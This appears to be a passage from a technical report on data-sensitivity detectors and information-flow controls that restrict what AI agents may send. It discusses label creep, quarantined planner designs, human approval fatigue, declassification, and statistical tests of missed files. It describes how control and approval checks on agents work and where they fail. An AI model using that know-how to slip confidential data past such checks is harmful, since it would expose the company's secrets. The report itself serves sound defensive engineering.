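| Where the agent works | Prevalence | Residual rate | Chance in 50 files | Chance in 200 files |
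|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing archive | 1% | 0.10% | 5% | 19% |
| Whole company | 4% | 0.42% | 19% | 57% |
| Legal department | 20% | 2.5% | 72% | 99% |

Recall could also be lower in the legal department, for example if the detector misses one of the department's standard forms. A company-wide figure would hide this. But when errors cluster, a single correction can remove many of them. If one invoice template causes most of the 1,920 false alarms, the company can remove those alarms by changing one rule.

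### Label creep

Label creep occurs when restrictive labels build up during a run until the agent can do little. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how label creep spreads when several agents work together, and whether arranging the agents differently can prevent it.

The experiment used a simulator without any language models. Most simulated tasks consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulator divided the calls among the agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received data from an agent with a secret label, got a secret label and kept it for the rest of the task, because the simulator had no way to relax a label.

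Gregory and colleagues measured "utility loss" as the share of tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. They compared the loss under each arrangement of agents with the loss under an ideal one, in which agents that needed each other's results had a direct link. The difference is the loss that a better arrangement could have avoided.

With five agents and four sensitive calls, the avoidable loss was about five percentage points when all messages passed through one central agent, four in a hierarchy and three in a ring. Arrangements with more direct links had less loss because messages leave their labels with the agents they pass through. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between loss and the share of possible links present was −0.96.

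Using more agents reduced the loss, because each agent has its own context and a label in one does not automatically affect the others. But more agents require more monitoring. If every agent is linked to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, also reduced the loss.

Neither change prevented label creep, and even the ideal arrangement lost some utility. When four of the 20 calls are themselves sensitive, at least 20% of calls have a secret label, so an avoidable loss of five points is fairly small by comparison. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to relax labels.

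The simulator counts calls that run under a secret label, not calls that a policy would block, so the loss in practice depends on what the agents are trying to do. Because the simulator treats all secret labels alike, a detector's false alarms would spread in the same way as correct labels and add to the loss.

Kim and colleagues measured how blocking actions affects task completion by real agents, running GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks. When no person was available to approve blocked actions, the agent completed all 24 runs whose inputs were either all trusted or all public, but only six of the 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential inputs. With an ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27, averaging about 2.5 approval requests per completed run.

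The perfect result on the 24 runs partly reflects a lenient policy. Kim and colleagues, like Kolluri and colleagues, let an agent send confidential data anywhere if everything it had read was trusted. Under a strict ban on sending confidential data, some of those runs could also have failed. The researchers set the file labels themselves, and a detector that raised false alarms would probably make more runs fail.

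### Isolating a second model

The quarantined model in FIDES limits label creep by keeping restricted text out of the planner's context. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o for both. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
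| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. It did worse on travel tasks, where the checks rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

These figures mainly show the effect of untrusted labels, because Costa and colleagues did not hide data from the planner on grounds of confidentiality in this test. Girrens and Wang found a similar effect in SPA, where turning on information flow control reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%. They attribute the drop mainly to the checks on trust. Neither result measures how much work a company would lose from sensitivity labels alone.

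Isolation does not make a secret safe to send. The quarantined model's summary of a confidential contract is still confidential, so the agent in the supply-contract example could not email it. But isolation lets the planner go on to send unrelated messages.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list, and a policy can treat such an answer more leniently because it contains little information. But twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possible values, enough to work out most prices. A company that relaxes the label on these answers would also need to limit their number.

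Kravchenko and colleagues create the isolation only when the agent needs it. Their system can start a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the restricted data and returns an answer from a fixed set of choices. Only the copy's context takes on the restrictive label. In tests on two benchmarks, agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

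None of these designs protects a file that the detector missed. FIDES hides data from the planner only if the data's label is stricter than the context's, so a confidential contract labeled public would go straight to the planner.

### Finer labels

Another way to limit label creep is to label smaller pieces of data. FIDES can label each field of a tool's result separately, so a secret in the body of an email need not restrict the use of its date. Kim and colleagues' system labels whole files but counts only the files a command opens. They compared it with a cruder version that treated the result of every command as untrusted and secret. Without approvals, their system completed 30 of the 51 office runs, and the cruder version completed 18.

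A system can also try to work out which inputs affected the model's answer and drop the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only those messages' labels.

Such methods can drop a label that should have stayed. *Sightline* (2026) tested its method with an agent based on the language model Qwen3-8B. The method removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow of information in 3.9% of runs. A company that used this method could lose the correct label on a secret its detector had found. These errors would add to the detector's own misses.

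*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. Such estimates could distinguish a summary that quotes a price from one that only mentions a contract. Someone would still have to decide how much an output may reveal, and the estimates would have their own error rate.

### Controlled release

Sometimes a company wants to send confidential data, for example when it tells a supplier the price they have agreed. Declassification is a deliberate decision to relax a label to allow this. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier research that classifies the rules for such decisions by what information a system releases, who may release it, and where and when. In the supply-contract example, a rule might allow the contract's owner to release the final price to that supplier once both sides have signed, but not the discounts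 considered during negotiation.

Kravchenko and colleagues make each approval apply to one exact action. If a manager approves an email, the agent can send that email to that recipient, but the label on its context stays the same. This prevents the agent from using one approval to send something else. It also means false alarms create a lot of work, because an agent that has read one wrongly flagged file may need a new approval for every message it sends.

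Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of requests by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so it could avoid actions that would fail a check. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES on AgentDojo. It can also ask a person to mark untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one decision replaces ten approvals. They chose not to offer this shortcut for confidential data, because whether it is right to share a secret depends on the situation.

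Frequent requests can make approval less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. An approver who sees many false alarms may therefore approve the one message that contains a secret. An approver also cannot correct a miss, because a file labeled public never triggers a request.

Redacting a text is another form of release. Kravchenko and colleagues' system lets approved programs produce a redacted copy with a less restrictive label. If such a program relies on a detector to find the sensitive parts, any that the detector misses stay in the copy under the less restrictive label.

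*Agent libOS* has a stricter rule: a classifier's result can block an action or refer it to a person, but can never be the reason for allowing one. If a company applied this rule to its sensitivity detector, a flag would restrict a file, and an unflagged file would keep its existing label. The 400 missed files would no longer become public by default. But the company would need some other reason, such as where a file came from, to let its agents send anything from the 94,080 harmless files that weren't flagged.

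## Testing a detector on one's own files and handling unlabelled data

A company that wants to know how many of its 94,480 unflagged files are sensitive has to read some of them. It cannot work out the number from published scores, because even one tool, Presidio, had F1 scores ranging from 0.14 to 0.83, depending on the text and on what counted as personal data.

### Sampling the unflagged files

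Lawyers in US civil cases have a similar problem when software picks out the documents they must hand to the other side. They draw a random sample of the documents the software rejected and read it to see how many it should have kept. They call this share "elusion", and it is the same thing as the residual rate. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, explain the practice for courts and litigants. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.)

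Suppose a share *q* of the unflagged files is sensitive. A random sample of *n* of them contains no sensitive files with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So if people read the *n* files and find no sensitive ones, the company can be 95% confident that *q* is at most 3/*n*. Lawyers call this the Rule of Three. For example, if a sample of 300 files contains no sensitive ones, the company can be 95% confident that *q* is at most 1%.

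A sample of 300 with no misses is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would occur 28% of the time even at the example company's true rate of 0.42%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that such samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. With an upper bound of 1%, the detector could still have missed 945 files. If it has found 3,600, its recall could be as low as 79%.

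In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 that the software rejected. Elusion is only 0.67%, but recall is about 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only ten missed documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the accepted documents as well, because sampling only the rejected ones can overestimate recall.

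### How many files a test needs

To measure recall directly, the company needs files it already knows are sensitive. If the detector flags all *n* of them, recall is at least 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Showing recall of at least 99% therefore takes 299 sensitive files, all of them flagged. If 4% of the company's files are sensitive and it has to find the 299 by random sampling, people must read about 7,500 files.

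| What the company wants to show | Files to read, if the detector misses none |
|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 sensitive files, or about 725 random ones |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 sensitive files, or about 7,500 random ones |
| Residual rate of at most 1% | 300 unflagged files |
| Residual rate of at most 0.1% | 3,000 unflagged files |
| Residual rate of at most 0.005% | 60,000 unflagged files |

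The last row is for the rate that kept the risk below 1% for an agent reading 200 files. Reading 60,000 files at two minutes each would take one person about a year. This company could stop at about 42,500, because that is nearly half of its 94,480 unflagged files. Few companies will read that many, so in practice most cannot show that a detector is good enough for such an agent, even if it is.

Departments differ, so each may need its own test. Showing 99% recall takes about 1,500 randomly chosen files from the legal department, where 20% are sensitive, and about 30,000 from the marketing archive, where 1% are.

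The calculation assumes a random sample of all sensitive files. Using files that staff have already labelled as sensitive would save work, but those files are probably easier to recognise than the rest.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 99.5% would pass the 299-file test only 22% of the time. The company can allow one miss if it tests 473 sensitive files. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the corresponding numbers for 80% recall as 14 files with no misses allowed, 22 with one and 30 with two.

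### Repeated tests and reviewers' mistakes

When a test fails, some legal teams adjust the detector and test again until a sample contains no misses. Lewis and colleagues show that this invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the residual rate is just over 1% and the adjustments don't lower it. Each fresh sample of 300 files still has a 5% chance of containing no misses, so the detector has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

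*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often a tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. The paper tests the method on records of programming agents, but it would also suit a detector whose errors cluster. After a company has corrected its rules for one badly laid-out form, it mainly needs to know how likely it is to meet another.

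Reviewers make mistakes too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If the company's reviewers miss 26% of sensitive files, as the first lawyer did in the White House test, then finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the residual rate at 1.35% rather than 1%.

Wrongly marking harmless files as sensitive distorts a recall test more than the opposite mistake. About 7,050 of the 7,500 random files would be harmless and unflagged. If reviewers wrongly called 1% of these sensitive, the detector would appear to have missed about 70 files, and the test allows none. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge the sample without knowing what the software decided, then recheck every disagreement and log each change of mind. This second review is essential at a recall of 99%.

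### Correcting a fallible automated reviewer

A language model could read all the unflagged files in place of people, but its own errors would distort the count. Prediction-powered inference corrects for them with a smaller human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's result for the whole collection and subtract the error they measure in the sample:

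estimate = model's share, all files − (model's share, sample − people's share, sample)

If people have read *n* files and only the model has read the other *N*, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*σ*²(model − people)/*n* + *σ*²(model)/*N*),

where *σ*² is the variance, and "model − people" is 0 when they agree on a file and 1 or −1 when they don't. With people alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(*σ*²(people)/*n*). The model therefore helps only if its errors vary less than the thing the company is trying to measure.

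This condition is hard to meet when misses are rare. Suppose people read 5,000 unflagged files and find 21 sensitive ones, and the company tests two models as reviewers on the same files. Each model overlooks three of the 21, but model A wrongly marks two harmless files as sensitive, while model B wrongly marks 82.

| Reviewer | Marked, all files | Marked, sample | Estimated residual rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
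|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Not applicable | 21 | 0.42% | ±0.18 |
| People and model A | 0.40% | 20 | 0.42% | ±0.10 |
| People and model B | 2.00% | 100 | 0.42% | ±0.37 |

Combined with model A's judgements, 5,000 human judgements are about as informative as 17,000 human judgements alone. The company would do better to ignore model B, although it wrongly marks fewer than 2% of harmless files as sensitive. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on ρ², which here is the squared correlation between the model's judgements and people's. A model is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. Model A's ρ² is 0.77 and model B's is 0.15.

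Published savings in human labels come from easier cases, where the category being counted is common, so they are weak evidence of the savings possible when the share is 0.42%. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports using 616 human labels instead of the 742 needed by the best competing method, a saving of 17%, in a test where 55% of the headlines were misinformation.

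The correction has other limits:

- The model must not have learned from the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions normally cost only efficiency, but that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the sample. Whoever writes the model's prompt should therefore not see those files.
- If the model and the reviewers agree on every file in the sample, the measured error has no variance and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. That is the clean-sample illusion again, and the Rule of Three is a safer guide to how often they might disagree elsewhere.
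- Arawjo's software refuses to report a result with fewer than 15 human labels. For rare misses, thousands of labels may still be too few.

The company can also choose which files people read. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) more often pick files the model is uncertain about, then give those files less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. They found that this sometimes did better than simple random sampling and sometimes worse. It may not help much here, because the classifier of diplomatic cables was usually confident when it was wrong.

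If the human-labelled sample comes mostly from one department, the estimate may be wrong for the others. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to recall and false-positive rates and shows how to adjust for differences between the labelled sample and the other files. The adjustment assumes that similar files are equally likely to be sensitive in both groups, which may not hold if two departments apply different rules to the same kind of contract.

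### Three ways to treat unlabelled files

Even after measuring a detector's accuracy well, the company must decide what an agent may do with a file that has no label. It can trust the detector, restrict the file until someone reviews it, or label the file by where it came from. To compare these options, suppose that none of the 100,000 files has a label and that the legal department holds 10,000 of them, 20% of which are sensitive.

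| Treatment | Sensitive files left open | Harmless files restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the detector | 400 | 1,920 |
| Restrict every file until someone reviews it | 0 | 96,000 |
| Restrict the legal department's folders | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Restrict those folders and whatever the detector flags elsewhere | 200 | 9,760 |

#### Trusting the detector

This treatment lets agents do the most work for the least effort. It makes sense where the company has measured the residual rate and could tolerate an occasional leak, for instance of an internal phone list. The main objection is that a file may also be unflagged because the detector lacked a category for it or never opened it. A company that trusts the detector should at least treat files the detector has never scanned as unknown.

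The product's own reports will not show the sensitive files it missed. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling per-policy coverage report* (2026) describes a new report in Microsoft Purview that compares a labelling policy's progress with its latest simulation. The report lists the files that Purview has labelled, those still pending and those where labelling failed, and it expires 30 days after the simulation.

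In the example, the report might show 5,400 of the 5,520 flagged files as labelled. That 98% rate would not measure the detector's accuracy, because the flagged files would include the 1,920 false alarms and the report would omit the 400 missed files. The report includes only files that the simulation or the policy has selected. The simulation is still a good time to test the detector. Before turning the policy on, people can read a random sample of the files it selected and another of the files it did not.

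In *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026), Åsne Holtklimpen complains that organisations spend far more time configuring protection than proving that it works. She suggests taking a document labelled Confidential and trying to use it, for example by sharing it with someone outside the organisation. This tests enforcement, but the company also needs the samples to test the labels.

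#### Restricting unknown files until someone reviews them

Here a missing label stops the agent from sending anything based on the file, so a file can't be released just because a detector missed something in it. That makes this the safest choice for a small collection with serious secrets, such as the papers for a merger. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a milder version for legal review, in which people read only the documents placed in a separate "uncertain" category.

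Reviewing all 100,000 files in advance, at two minutes each, would take people more than 3,300 hours. If they review only the files that agents open, the ten unlabelled files in the supply-contract example take 20 minutes, and the labels are then available for later runs. But the supplier has to wait for the email during the review, and nearly every run will stop until most files have labels, because label creep means that a single unknown file restricts everything the agent writes afterwards. If nine files in ten have no label, an agent that opens five files chosen at random has a one in 100,000 chance of finding them all labelled.

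Approvers pay less attention as requests accumulate, so the company may also end up replacing a detector that has a measured error rate with people whose error rate is unknown. It can measure the approvers' error rate by adding files with known answers to the queue.

#### Labelling by source, owner or folder

A company can label files by where they are stored or where they came from, without looking at their contents. For example, it can label everything in the merger team's folder Highly Confidential and everything downloaded from its public website Public. This works for a memo with a negotiated price, which most detectors would miss, and for scanned pages that they cannot read. It also gives the company a reason to release a file, which it doesn't have when a detector simply finds nothing.

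Microsoft has extended this method in stages. In 2022 it introduced default labels for document libraries, the folders of a SharePoint site. The labels at first applied only to new files, but *SharePoint Online to Apply Default Sensitivity Labels to Modified Documents* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2022) reported an extension to existing files that people edited. Older files that nobody edited stayed unlabelled. A new policy puts the library's default label on these files if they are Office files or PDFs. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) reports that each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites.

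The limit matters less if the company's secrets are concentrated in a few sites. Ten sites are plenty for the merger team, the board and the research laboratory. But a company with 500 sites would cover only 2% of them, and would have to rely on a detector or a reviewer for old files on the rest.

Folders are also a crude guide to sensitivity when their contents are mixed. In the table, restricting the legal department's folders protects only half of the company's sensitive files, and four of every five files it restricts are harmless. Collab365's *Microsoft plans default sensitivity labels on new SharePoint libraries this autumn* warns that badly chosen defaults can block legitimate sharing. A lenient default instead allows access to files that nobody has checked.

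Microsoft's "secure by default" guidance tells administrators to combine the methods by setting labels for sites and libraries, then adding automatic labelling based on content. This can be worthwhile. In the last row of the table, adding the detector to the folder rule reduces the number of exposed files from 2,000 to 200, though it also restricts another 1,760 harmless ones.

### Labels on files that Copilot creates

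Labelling by source can also cover an agent's output. Since 1 July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data it used. This is a commercial use of the join operation from information flow control. Copilot in Word had done this since early 2024, but generated files did not inherit labels automatically until the July 2026 change.

Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested whether a new file inherits the label of its source, using an invented acquisition called Project Atlas. He asked Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation into a Word report, and the report had that label when he opened it, although he had not chosen one. He calls this "classification by provenance", because the label comes from the source and Copilot does not judge the new text. He also points out that the evidence is the label Word displays, and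 that Copilot's statement that the file had kept its classification proves nothing, since a model wrote it.

A single demonstration cannot show how often label inheritance fails, and Kusenberg advises against assuming that every agent or file type works the same way. If Copilot cannot apply a label, it notifies the user, so the safeguard depends on someone being there to read the notice and resolve the problem before sharing the file.

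An unlabelled source has no label for Copilot's output to inherit. If the two labelled files in the supply-contract example were both General, Copilot's report would inherit that label even if it quoted the price from the unlabelled memo.

### Joining two detectors

A company that finds its detector misses too many sensitive files may add another detector. Flagging a file when any detector flags it raises both recall and false alarms, while requiring detectors to agree lowers both, as the combination of 13 detectors showed. A second check of flagged files, like the one for table columns, is one way to require agreement.

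How much the company gains depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of sensitive files and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Replacing *m* with the false-positive rate in the same formula gives the share of harmless files that both detectors flag. The next table shows the results of combining two detectors that each have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

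| Rule | Errors | Recall | Missed files | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | Not applicable | 90% | 400 | 1,920 |
| Flag if either does | Independent | 99% | 40 | 3,802 |
| Flag if either does | Correlation of 0.5 | 94.5% | 220 | 2,861 |
| Flag if both do | Independent | 81% | 760 | 38 |
| Flag if both do | Correlation of 0.5 | 85.5% | 580 | 979 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the either-or rule removes nine in ten misses but doubles the false alarms. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes fewer than half of the misses, and if they are identical, using both detectors is no better than using one.

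A pattern matcher and a language model work differently, but their errors are unlikely to be completely independent. Both will miss a number that the text recognition software has garbled, and both may lack a category for unpublished prices. The company can check how much their errors overlap by running both on the same 300 sensitive files. Suppose each misses 30. If their errors were independent, about three files would be missed by both. If 16 or 17 were missed by both, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5.

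Three such detectors with independent errors would reach a recall of 99.9%, enough for the agent that reads 200 files. They would also flag 5.9% of harmless files, so only about 5% of runs with 50 harmless files would have no false alarms.

### Scanning on reading or using a stored verdict

Any of these detectors can run when an agent opens a file, or in advance with the result stored as a label. A stored label is available immediately, so the company can use a detector that is accurate but slow. People can also audit the label before the agent relies on it.

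Its weakness is that labels can be out of date, as Purview's stored classifications can. Microsoft says that since April 2026 administrators have been able to let automatic labelling override labels that people chose and remove a label from files that no longer meet a policy's conditions. The option is off by default. If a company turns it on and then narrows a pattern too far, the detector could miss sensitive data in old files and remove their correct labels.

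Scanning each file when the agent reads it applies the current rules to the current text, and covers files that no earlier scan has reached. The agent has to wait for the scan, which took up to a minute and a half per table in the tests on spreadsheets. The company also needs a rule for scans that fail or run out of time, and the cautious rule is to treat the file as unknown.

Ahmadia and colleagues note that language models' verdicts can vary slightly from one run to the next. An agent that reopens a file may therefore get a different answer. In the extreme case, if a detector with 90% recall made a fresh, independent decision each time, a sensitive file would have a 27% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. Keeping the strictest verdict so far prevents a file that has been flagged once from getting through on a later attempt.

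A company can combine the two approaches by storing each verdict with the file version and detector version used. When an agent opens a file, the system uses the stored verdict if both versions are current and rescans the file otherwise. Most reads are then fast, and the delays occur only for files whose stored verdicts are least reliable.

Whichever approach it chooses, the company should draw some of its test sample from the files its agents open, as recorded in their activity logs. A random sample of the whole archive may be mostly old files that no agent will ever read, while an agent in the legal department works every day in the folders where misses are most common.
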